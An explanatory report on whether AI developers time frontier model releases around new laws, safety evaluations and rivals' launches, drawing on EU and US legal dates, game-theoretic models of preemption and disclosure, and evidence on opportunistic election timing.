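# Do AI developers time model releases around new rules, safety evaluations and rivals' launches?

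## Release dates and the events that might move them

An AI developer releases a model when it makes the model available to users outside the company, whether in a preview for a few customers, through a paid programming interface, in a consumer app, or as a file of downloadable weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The developer usually chooses the date. For a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available, the date can determine which legal duties apply, how much anyone knows about the model's risks when people start using it, and how much attention it gets relative to competing products. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta may therefore have reasons to release earlier or later than they otherwise would, but it is much harder to find out whether they act on those reasons.

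### From training run to general release

Developers first train a frontier model on thousands of chips, adjusting its weights until it predicts text and other data well. They then train it further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that people or automatic checks prefer. This produces a series of saved versions, and staff choose one as the candidate for release. This choice is the first point at which the developer has real freedom over the date. More training could nearly always improve the model a little, so no technical event marks it as finished.

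Testing and internal use come next and often overlap. Staff and outside evaluators measure what the candidate can do, look for dangerous abilities such as helping to build weapons or break into computer systems, and check whether its safeguards work. Governments sometimes take part. According to EY's *Executive action alert*, the Trump administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, access to their models before release. The company's own engineers may already rely on the candidate for daily work. The developer can keep the candidate at this stage for as long as it likes.

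Many models then go to a small group of customers or partners in a limited preview. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up, pays or downloads it. Around that time the developer normally publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

A preview already counts as a release in the broad sense, because outsiders are using the model, but statutes use their own definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines "deploy" as letting an outside party use, change or copy a frontier model, or build it into other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Giving a laboratory access to test the model for hazards would thus not count as deployment, but letting a bank try it on real paperwork during a preview would seem to count. The test in EU law is "placing on the market", the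 first supply of a model in the EU. If a developer launches in the United States in July and in Europe in September, only the September date matters for that test.

The developer also has some say over what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an old one, but it leaves large developers to describe, in their own published safety frameworks, how they decide when a modification is substantial. A company can change its duties by changing the date, region or kind of access for a release, or the label on an update, and release dates reflect only some of these changes.

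### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger is an event that changes how much a developer gains by releasing a model on one day instead of another. The main triggers here are new rules, safety evaluations and rivals' launches.

A rule trigger is a date in a law, order or agreement. The date is usually public months ahead and is the same for every company, so a developer can plan around it and an outsider can work out from the text who would gain. Sometimes the terms are confidential, and outsiders cannot tell where the cut-offs lie. In September 2026, a group of advocates had to ask President Trump to publish the government's new framework for reviewing frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

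The result of a safety or capability test might move a release date. A developer that expects an unfavorable result may prefer to launch before the test ends, while one that expects a favorable result may wait so that it can publish it. The developer sees the result first, and outsiders often never learn when it arrived.

Rivals' launches are the least predictable of the three, because companies tend to keep their dates secret until shortly beforehand and competitors act on rumour. A developer may launch early to get ahead of a rival, which economists call preemption. It may also release its own model within days of the rival's launch, or wait until that launch is getting less coverage.

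Timing a release can therefore mean delaying it as well as hurrying it. A developer might wait for a legislature to soften a rule, for a government reviewer to finish, or for a better test score. Delays are harder to trace than hurried launches, whose dates anyone can look up, because a postponed launch may never have had a public date.

### The successive dates of a rule

A single rule has several dates, and a developer may respond to any of them. Companies learn what may be coming when the rule is proposed, and its text becomes final when it is adopted. The duty starts to bind on the application date, but authorities cannot punish a breach until the enforcement date, which is sometimes much later. If lawmakers have exempted products already on the market (called grandfathering), that exemption may end on a separate date. A change in behaviour after a rule is announced or expected but before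 it applies is called an anticipation effect.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's 2026 amendment of its AI Act, went from proposal to law in just over eight months. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates the European Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025 and the political agreement between Parliament and Council to 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One of its main effects was to postpone the duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems (those used in areas such as hiring or credit) from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement took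 legal effect only six days before the original deadline, so a company could have rushed such a system out in July to beat a deadline that was then postponed.

Other rules have shifted in the same way. New York's frontier AI law was originally due to take effect 90 days after enactment, in March 2026, but the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* changed the date to 1 January 2027. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the US executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to a month of early access, while an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Anyone looking for an anticipation effect has to consider what developers expected at the time, which may differ from the final rules.

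The EU dates for general-purpose models are further apart. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 2 August 2025 as the date the duties began to apply. Penalties for the providers of these models did not start until 2 August 2026, according to Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*. The EU AI Act's *Article 111* gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. In principle, then, placing a model on the EU market on 1 August 2025 instead of 2 August gave its provider two more years to comply, although a provider that missed the cut-off faced no fine during the first of those years either.

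Article 111 also grandfathers other systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them start to apply are exempt indefinitely unless their designs change significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption gives developers a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes. AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video get a much shorter exemption from the duty to mark their output in machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, and later ones had to comply at once.

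If companies respond to a cut-off like this, their launches should bunch, with more just on the favourable side and fewer just past it than one would expect without the cut-off. Researchers can measure bunching by estimating the normal pattern from launches well away from the cut-off and comparing it with the count on each side. The shortfall afterwards matters as much as the surplus before, because a busy July suggests that companies moved launches forward if August is empty, but just a busy summer if August is busy too. The method needs many launches, but only a handful of companies release frontier models.

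### The main legal dates

In the United States, the rules come from three states and the White House. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists start dates of 1 January 2026 for California's SB 53 and 1 January 2027 for the New York and Illinois laws. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* confirms the New York date and says Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put their heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

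The start date for Illinois's transparency reports, which must accompany each new model, is less clear. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 but delays the safety framework and yearly outside audits until 1 January 2028. It gives no separate date for the transparency reports, so on a plain reading they are required from 2027. A law firm's summary, Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, gives 2028 instead. The later date makes some sense, since large developers must report on assessments they make under the framework, but the Act does not state it.

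The federal measures are voluntary, and the White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, disclaims any licensing requirement. The order told agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". This period comes before the limited preview, which itself precedes general release. The agencies' 60-day deadline is 1 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

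In September 2026 six companies also signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. On 3 December the two sides set dates for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives 31 January 2027 as the date for the minimum control standards.

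| Date | Rule | What starts | Act that triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market from this date |
| 1 January 2026 | California SB 53 | Transparency reports; safety frameworks | Deploying a new or substantially modified model; for frameworks, being a large developer |
| 2 June 2026 (framework due 1 August) | US executive order | Early government access, up to 30 days | None: voluntary, before release to trusted partners |
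| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Fines on providers of general-purpose models | Breaching a duty that already applies |
| 31 December 2026 | White House accord | Outside auditors in place | Having signed; voluntary |
| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Transparency reports; frameworks; state disclosure filing | Deploying, for reports; being a large developer, for frameworks; developing, deploying or operating a model, for the filing |
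| 1 January 2027 | Illinois Act | State disclosure filing; possibly transparency reports | Developing, deploying or operating a model, for the filing; deploying, for reports |
| 31 January 2027 | White House accord | Minimum control standards | Having signed; voluntary |
| 2 August 2027 | EU AI Act | End of grandfathering | Having placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois Act | Frameworks; yearly outside audits | Being a large developer |

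The last column matters most for timing. A developer can avoid a duty by releasing early only if the duty depends on the release date, as the EU's two-year exemption and the state transparency reports do. For example, a model that a company deployed in California in December 2025 needed no report under SB 53 unless the company later modified it substantially. Most of the other duties apply to the company regardless of what it releases or when, so an early launch doesn't postpone an audit or a state filing.

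The fines are also too small to explain much. KPMG gives the maximum in California as $1 million per violation, and in New York and Illinois as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that counts as large under these laws, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. If these laws affect release dates at all, it is more likely because developers need time to finish and publish risk assessments by launch day, or because the contents could embarrass them.

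### What would count as evidence

The legal texts can show that developers have an incentive to time releases, but not that release dates fit that incentive, let alone that a developer moved a date because of it. Evidence that a developer did so comes in three levels of strength.

The weakest evidence of deliberate timing is a release date close to a trigger. Developers commonly say that they ship when a model is ready, and that alone would produce many coincidences. About 89 days of 2026 fall within two weeks of at least one of the legal dates in the table, so a developer that released on random days would land in one of those windows about a quarter of the time. Rivals' launches are even more frequent. If a company's competitors together released 24 models a year at random, the chance that at least one of those launches fell within three days of the company's own would be 1 − e^(−24 × 7/365),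 or about 37 percent. Real launches also cluster because companies buy the same new chips at about the same time and prefer not to launch over holidays. The state laws all start on New Year's Day, so a quiet first week of January could simply reflect the holiday and would show very little about the laws' effect.

A release date that departs from a documented plan is stronger evidence. The plan might appear in a contract, a notice to business customers or a leaked schedule, but it must predate the developer's knowledge of the trigger. Software projects slip for many ordinary reasons, so a launch two weeks ahead of schedule is stronger evidence than one two weeks late. Even an early launch may have another cause, such as a test that finished early.

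The strongest evidence of why a company chose a release date is a record of its reasons, such as a message between executives, the minutes of a meeting, or testimony from someone who took part in the decision. A private note from the time is more reliable than a later public explanation, because a company has reason to attribute a delay to caution and an early launch to good engineering. Former employees may also have their own motives. A note that mentions a rival or a deadline may show only that someone raised the subject, not that it affected the date. The most useful record would also include the date the company would have chosen if the rival or deadline had not been a factor.

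## Formal models of when a developer releases

When there is no record of why a company chose a release date, a formal model can at least show what the company had to gain. The model derives the date a profit-seeking developer would choose under stated assumptions. It shows whether developers have an incentive to time releases, how the size of that incentive depends on market shares or compliance costs, and what pattern of release dates to expect if developers respond to it.

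### The race to be first

The standard theory of such races comes from Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). In their model, two firms can each adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Waiting saves money, but the first adopter earns extra profit until the other follows. In earlier models, firms committed to adoption dates in advance, and the first adopter earned more. Fudenberg and Tirole let each firm watch the other and respond at once. If leading is then much more profitable than following, the firm that expects to follow will adopt a little sooner, its rival will adopt sooner still, and this continues until leading and following are equally profitable.

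Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, adapts this argument to AI developers. Two firms start work on the same day and each releases one product. A product's quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first to release takes a fixed share of the market, more than half, and the second takes the rest. A firm's profit is the quality of its product at release, multiplied by its market share and discounted for delay.

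In Qi's numerical example, quality after time t is 1 − e^(−γt), with γ = 1, and firms discount the future at a rate r of 0.1. A firm with no rival picks the t that maximizes e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)). This is the point where the proportional growth in quality has slowed to the discount rate, at t = ln 11, or about 2.40. Quality is then 0.91 and the discounted value of the whole market is 0.715.

Now add a rival, and suppose the first to release gets 60 percent of the market. If both firms planned to launch at 2.40 and split the market, each would earn 0.358. Either could earn nearly 0.429 by launching a moment earlier, so the plan collapses, and so does any slightly earlier plan. The undercutting stops where leading is worth no more than following. A firm that has already lost the race has nobody left to beat, so it waits until 2.40 and earns 0.4 × 0.715 = 0.286. The leader's date therefore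 solves

0.6 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.286,

which gives t ≈ 0.72 and a quality of 0.51. The race cuts the leader's development time by 70 percent, and each firm earns a fifth less than if both could have committed to wait.

The same equation gives the leader's date for other market shares:

| Leader's market share | Leader releases at | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 |
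| 51% | 1.67 | 0.81 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Even a 51–49 split brings the release forward by 30 percent, because profit changes very little around the best date. A lone firm that released at 1.67 would lose only 4 percent of its value, so a small advantage from going first outweighs the loss.

A preemption race of this kind should produce one early launch followed by a long gap. Qi instead states that both firms release at the early date, and treats a cluster of launches in November 2025 as confirmation. But in Qi's model, if both firms launched at 0.72 and split the market, each would earn 0.238, less than the 0.286 available to a firm that lets its rival go first and waits. A related study of investment races, *Quick or Persistent?* (2015), gives each firm an even chance of becoming leader or follower when the two roles have equal payoffs. Simultaneous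 moves are a risk only once leading has become strictly better. Launches a few days apart therefore need some other explanation, such as a quick response to a rival's announcement.

Qi also concludes that more competitors mean earlier releases, because the followers have to share what the leader leaves. But the leader's release date depends only on the ratio of the leader's share to each follower's, so extra rivals bring the date forward only if they raise that ratio, which is an input to the game. With three firms and the leader's share still at 60 percent, each follower gets 20 percent and the date falls to 0.28. If the leader instead keeps the same three-to-two edge over each rival, it gets 43 percent, each follower gets 29 percent, and the date stays at 0.72.

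### How long the prize lasts

In Qi's model, the leader permanently keeps 60 percent of the market, even after a rival arrives with a product of quality 0.91 against the leader's 0.51. Sales data suggest that buyers are much less loyal. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its initial launch period and about 96 percent within a year. Newer models from rivals took roughly four fifths of what it lost. OpenRouter's customers can switch suppliers by changing one line of text, so they are probably the least loyal part of the market. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data and are likely to switch more slowly.

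If the reward for releasing first fades within months, a developer has little reason to release an unfinished model. Timing still matters when revenue depends on how a model compares with others on sale that week, because a finished model loses value while it waits for release.

Zhang and colleagues built a second game around this idea, using their estimates of how buyers respond to capability. Two developers face a research frontier that advances steadily. Every month, each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a model at the frontier or lets its current model age. The developers take turns in the lead and never release in the same month. If a release costs 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four to six times a year, typically one or two months after its rival. At 4 to 6 percent, each releases a little more than once a year, five or six months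 after its rival. Between 1 and 3 percent, the game has no stable solution of the kind they looked for. This is a limitation because their own rough estimate of the cost runs from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent.

In their data, the response to a rival's release may be faster than the game predicts. Anthropic, which led the marketplace for most of the roughly 116-week period, released 8 of the 30 frontier models, with a median wait of one week after a rival's most recent release. If the other 22 models had been released at random times over the period, the median wait would have been between three and four weeks. But eight releases are too few to rule out coincidence.

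The two games also lead to different conclusions about whether competition makes firms release too early. In Zhang and colleagues' game, a planner who cared about buyers as well as developers would release more often than the competing firms do, because buyers benefit from every improvement. In Qi's game, a planner would wait longer than the firms do. The main difference is that only Qi's game includes harm to the public.

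*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is a third attempt to gauge the prize, although it concerns the speed of research and not release dates. In its illustrative calibration, three competing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on research effort would lengthen this to 69 months. Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between the two scenarios to the contest for commercial leadership in the baseline case, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation, and 44 percent if the technology is less dangerous. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make that choice profitable, rather than estimating the prize from market data.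 The contest's share is large because it includes everything that the other forces in the calculation do not explain.

When moving first pays, the most aggressive race is only one possible outcome. According to *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015), preemption can be milder when the players expect good enough payoffs from continuing to wait. Developers that compete again with every new generation of models may have such payoffs to protect, unlike the firms in Qi's model, which release only once.

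### Whether waiting makes a model safer

In Qi's game, harm falls as quality rises, and a perfect product does no harm. This assumption is reasonable for defects such as wrong medical advice or leaks of private data, which more work will probably reduce. It is wrong for dangers that come from ability itself, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, because extra months of work may make the model more dangerous.

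Gan assumes the opposite, that more capable models are more dangerous and only accumulated safety research reduces the risk. A year of safety research at the assumed rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay is valuable in that calibration because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, an extra month can mean another month of exposure. A later release is therefore safer only if the developer's safeguards improve faster than the model's dangerous abilities grow, and readers cannot tell from the release date alone whether they do.

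Qi's firms also bear none of the harm they cause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a disaster caused by either of two firms would end all future profit for both. The risk of disaster rises as the more capable firm gets further ahead of safety research. In one example, a firm advancing at full speed raises its own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, while safety research advances at half that speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, each gives up profit growth of 0.5. A firm that slows alone gives up 1, because its rival still advances at full speed.

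When the effective disaster rate is below 0.5, the firms race. Above 1, racing all the time is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. Between the two values, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. How much firms race therefore depends on how much danger they think they face, which outsiders cannot easily observe.

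Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain restraint only if this delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a firm build a bigger secret lead before its rival responds. Rivals learn about each other's progress from releases, so a late release may leave them unsure how far a developer has got and whether it is holding a model back for safety or hiding a lead.

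Whether withholding a model protects anyone also depends on who can get something similar elsewhere. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) assumes for illustration that sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43. At those rates, 61 percent of these attackers but only 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute after a year of withholding. Casual attackers, who have few other sources, would gain the most from an early release.

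*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a developer chooses how long selected defenders can use a new model to find and repair software flaws before everyone gets it. Giving defenders a head start was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the simulations, depending on the model. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks. That figure is uncertain because it depends on an assumed cost of delay, a developer that cares about defenders' losses as much as its own costs, and estimates of each model's skills from a panel of five AI-simulated experts.

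In the model, the head start shrinks in steps as the developer loses more by waiting. Qi similarly finds that a bigger advantage from being first shortens staged releases. A rival's launch could therefore lead a developer to cut short a limited preview without changing the model's first release date, and a study that records only that date would miss the effect.

### Beating a legal deadline

A legal cut-off is simpler to model than a race, because no rival can move it. The following example uses invented figures. Suppose that, without the rule, a developer would release a model x days after the cut-off. Bringing the release forward by x days costs ½kx² dollars, where k determines how quickly the cost rises. The x is squared because the first day might require only some overtime, while the tenth might mean dropping part of the training or testing. Releasing before the cut-off saves the developer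 C dollars, because the rule then exempts the model.

The developer moves the release if ½kx² is less than C, or equivalently if x is less than √(2C/k). With C at $2 million and k at $20,000 per day squared, the limit is √200, or about 14 days. Bringing forward a model due ten days after the cut-off would cost $1 million and save $2 million, so the developer moves it. Bringing forward one due 20 days after would cost $4 million for the same saving, so the developer keeps the original date.

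Moving a release earlier than necessary only makes the developer worse off, so the releases that move should fall on the last day or two before the cut-off. Releases would then spike just before the cut-off, almost stop for the next 14 days, and return to normal after that. In practice the spike would be less sharp, because a developer that can't be sure of finishing on time will aim for a few days early.

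The table assumes that the whole industry releases 60 models a year, spread evenly, and keeps k at $20,000.

| Saving from beating the cut-off | Releases move if due within | Expected number that move |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.4 days | 0.2 |
| $200,000 | 4.5 days | 0.7 |
| $2 million | 14 days | 2.3 |
| $8 million | 28 days | 4.6 |

Small savings move few releases because they matter only to models that were already due within days of the cut-off. The length of the gap grows with the square root of the saving, so doubling the gap takes four times the saving. Even the $2 million case would be hard to detect because, at 60 releases a year, a fortnight with no releases happens by chance about one time in ten. A single deadline could reveal only a very strong response, so a study of weaker ones would have to combine several deadlines.

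Three changes make the example more realistic. If rescheduling a launch also has a fixed cost, say $1.5 million for rebooked advertising and customer notices, only $500,000 of the saving is left to pay for speeding up the work, and the limit falls to 7 days. If the fixed cost is above $2 million, no launch is rescheduled. If developers think there is only an even chance that the rule will start on time, the saving is worth half as much to them and the limit is 10 days. That doubt was reasonable for the EU's high-risk duties, which lawmakers did postpone. But a developer that knows the date a year ahead can plan its training schedule around it. If that cuts k to $5,000, the limit doubles to 28 days.

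In real cases, the hard part is estimating C. The EU, for example, exempts general-purpose models released before its August 2025 cut-off until August 2027. Zhang and colleagues found that four leading developers stop serving a model a median of 16 months after releasing it. A typical model released just before the cut-off would therefore be withdrawn by about December 2026, eight months before it had to comply. Its developer would avoid the duty for that model altogether, which makes the exemption more valuable than a postponement. But a developer that planned to release another model in Europe soon afterwards would need most of the same paperwork and procedures anyway, so the saving might still be small. The saving is probably even smaller for California's transparency reports, at least for companies that already publish system cards.

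By the same reasoning, a developer that expects a rule to get easier would delay releases due shortly before the change until it takes effect, leaving a gap in releases before that date and a spike after it.

### Launching before test results arrive

Safety evaluations create a different incentive because they change what people believe about a product. The basic theory comes from two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, which each explain why buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. The argument assumes that a seller can hide a test result but cannot fake one.

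Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers value each model at the score they expect it to have. If nobody published, buyers would assume a score of 50, so every developer above 50 would publish. The unpublished scores would then average 25, so developers between 25 and 50 would gain by publishing too. That would lower the average to 12.5, and the process would continue until only the developers with the worst scores had nothing to gain. Buyers can therefore assume the worst about any developer that doesn't publish, and the others publish without a law requiring it.

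The argument fails if buyers can't tell whether a result exists, as Ronald Dye argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that 75 of 100 developers have a score and 25 have not finished testing. A silent developer might not have a score yet, so buyers don't assume the worst. The threshold for publishing settles at 33. The 50 developers with higher scores publish them, and the 25 with lower scores keep quiet. Buyers value all 50 silent developers at 33, even one that knows its score is 5. This is the correct average for the group, because the 25 developers without scores average 50 and the 25 with low scores average about 17.

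This cover shrinks as testing becomes more common. If 99 of the 100 developers had results, the threshold would fall to 9. The cover also disappears if outsiders know when a test finished, because it depends on their uncertainty about whether bad results exist. A launch date that plausibly comes before the end of testing can create that uncertainty.

In the cases above, the developer already knows its score. A developer can also launch before it finds out, but the benefit of doing so is less clear. If the developer and the public have the same expectations, the public's estimate before the test already equals the average of its possible estimates afterwards. A developer that skips the test avoids the risk of a bad surprise but also gives up the chance of a good one.

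The gain has to come from somewhere else, and a short calculation shows where. Let waiting for the result cost the developer D. A bad result would reduce the model's revenue by L if it came out before launch. The developer privately puts the chance of a bad result at b, while the public, seeing an early launch, puts it at a. Suppose the model earns a fraction f of its revenue before the result becomes public. Finally, launching a model that turns out to be flawed costs the developer H in accidents, repairs and lawsuits, which it would have avoided by waiting. The developer's expected gain from launching early is

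D + f × (b − a) × L − b × H.

When a and b are equal, the middle term is zero, and the developer launches early only if the delay would cost more than the expected damage. Suppose D is $5 million, H is $20 million and both probabilities are 40 percent. Launching early would lose $3 million, so the developer waits. Now suppose the public thinks the chance of a bad result is only 20 percent, L is $100 million and half the revenue comes in before the result. The middle term adds $10 million, so launching early gains $7 million, because the developer knows more than its customers even though it has not seen the result.

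Fast-moving markets make f large. Zhang and colleagues found that frontier models lose about 7 percent of their market share every week. If the market isn't growing, a model whose revenue falls at that rate earns nearly 60 percent of its first-year total in the first twelve weeks. A safety result that arrives three months after launch would come too late to affect most of the first-year revenue. The figure is lower if the market is growing.

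A careful public would become suspicious of early launches. That suspicion pushes a up towards b and removes the gain, unless enough developers launch early for innocent reasons such as a rival's release or a conference date. Voters face the same problem when a government calls an early election, since the date may mean that ministers expect bad news. Suspicion has a limited effect on a company whose customers pay little attention to safety results, but L is small for such a company, so it has little reason to avoid a bad result.

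The calculation also leaves out test results that oblige the developer to act. Under its own safety policy, a company may have to add safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that it has a dangerous ability. Launching before the test finishes postpones these consequences, whatever the public believes. Strict rules for handling bad results can strengthen this motive for launching early, and may make it stronger than the motive based on public beliefs.

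Competition adds pressure to act on less information. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), two players each learn privately whether a move is a good idea, and each fears that the other will move first. This fear makes them move earlier, sometimes at the very start, before either has learned anything. Moving first is also a bad sign, because a player is more likely to be first when the move is a bad idea. A developer that launches before a rival with a similar product might ask whether the rival has found a problem that its own tests missed.

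### Releasing a model to change the rules

In the models so far, the rule is fixed and developers adjust to it, but a release might also change the rule. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this possibility in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, using existing records of about 80,000 simulated games in which 13 language models bargained, traded and persuaded one another.

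In their setup, two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to act for them. A regulator chooses the rules of the market, such as whether the two sides can exchange messages or how many rounds they have. The regulator works out which models Alice and Bob would pick under each set of rules, then adopts the rules with the fairest or most efficient result. For every possible starting list of available models, the researchers added one new model and repeated the calculation, which came to 53,079 comparisons for each type of game and each goal.

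In their main example, four models are available and the regulator wants a fair division of a sum of money. Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50 and the fairness score is 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the regulator kept the old rules, Alice would use the new model and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that score 0.990. Neither side uses the new model under these rules, but its availability still raises what Alice gets to 0.52 and lowers what Bob gets to 0.46. The researchers call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect.

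The effect appeared in up to roughly three in ten of the cases where a release helped one side and hurt the other. More generally, 43 to 53 percent of releases meant that the old rules were no longer the best ones. Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining games with a fairness goal, its rate rose from 25.0 to 40.6 percent, because a new release could now change both the choice of rules and the choice of ban.

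The simulation is weak evidence about real releases. The researchers tried every possible addition and counted the outcomes without modelling a developer's decision to release, so the rates measure how often an opportunity arises, not how often a developer would notice or use it. The models are also old, with none newer than February 2025. The simulated regulator knows exactly how every model would perform under every set of rules and can change the rules freely. The researchers also counted any shift in opposite directions, however small.

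The simulation has no dates either, but its mechanism depends on the order of events. Alice gains because she releases her model before the regulator makes its final choice. A real developer would have the same opportunity between a rule's proposal and its adoption, while officials are still deciding which kinds of model the rule has to accommodate. Once the rule is final, the developer gains only if officials reopen it. In the example, a regulator that refused to change the rules would have lost only 0.014 points of fairness, and Alice would have benefited from her new model only by using it.

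## Evidence from governments that choose their election dates

The models above show when a developer would benefit from timing a release, but not whether people who control a date use that control to their advantage. Political scientists have decades of evidence on this, because many governments can call an election before their term runs out. Schleiter and Tavits (2016) found in *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing* that 28 of 35 post-war European constitutions gave the government some say over the election date.

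A prime minister considering an early election is in much the same position as a developer with a nearly finished model. Both choose when they will be judged, and both know things their audience doesn't, such as an inflation forecast or a preliminary safety result. A prime minister who goes early risks the rest of the current term, and a developer who does so loses time for training and testing. The timing is opportunistic when either picks a date because conditions happen to be favourable.

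### Waiting for good conditions or creating them

Kayser (2005), in *Who Surfs, Who Manipulates?*, distinguishes "surfing", in which a government waits for a good moment to call an election, from "manipulation", in which it intervenes in the economy to win votes.

The theory that governments manipulate the economy before elections goes back to William Nordhaus's *The Political Business Cycle* (1975). In Nordhaus's model, voters judge a government mostly on the recent state of the economy. Extra spending or cheaper credit lowers unemployment quickly, but the inflation it causes comes later. A government can therefore stimulate the economy just before an election and deal with the inflation afterwards, when voters have years to forget it before the next election. Nordhaus (1989) later traced the theory to the fact that voters care about the economy and politicians care about power.

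The evidence that governments can create a boom when they want one is fairly weak. According to *Political Cycles and the Macroeconomy*, governments occasionally loosen monetary or fiscal policy briefly around elections, but growth does not rise significantly. There is better evidence for "surfing", where governments call elections when the economy is already doing well. Schleiter and Belu (2018), in *Electoral incumbency advantages and the introduction of fixed parliamentary terms*, review studies of Japan, India and Canada in which a strong or improving economy made an early election more likely, although some cross-country studies found no such pattern.

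Kayser's model implies that governments that control the election date will manipulate the economy less, presumably because they can wait for good conditions instead of creating them. Earlier research was contradictory on this point, according to *Opportunistic election timing, a complement or substitute for economic manipulation?*. Similarly, an AI developer can hold a model until a favourable test result comes in, or tune it to do well on the tests it plans to report. If the two are substitutes, a developer that loses control over its release dates might put more effort into tuning.

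### Early elections as a sign of trouble ahead

Surfing, or calling an election while conditions are good, may gain a government less than it expects because voters can draw conclusions from the date. Smith (2003), in *Election Timing in Majoritarian Parliaments*, assumes that leaders can predict their own future performance better than voters can. Leaders who expect to still be popular in a year have little reason to hurry, while those who expect trouble want the election first. Voters who see an unexpectedly early election should therefore think less of the government, much as buyers should distrust a seller who keeps a test result private.

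Smith's main example is Margaret Thatcher's first term as British prime minister. She was very popular after the Falklands war of 1982 and could have waited until May 1984, but in May 1983 she called an election for June. In her memoirs she mentioned fears that inflation would pick up later in the year and make the economy look a little worse by autumn. A Gallup poll just before the announcement put support for the Conservatives at 49 percent, and they got 42.2 percent in the election. They still won 397 of 650 seats, because two rival groups split the opposition vote.

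Harold Wilson's Labour government had trailed the Conservatives in the polls for three years when it overtook them in May 1970. Wilson called a snap election and lost, with the Conservatives winning 330 of 630 seats.

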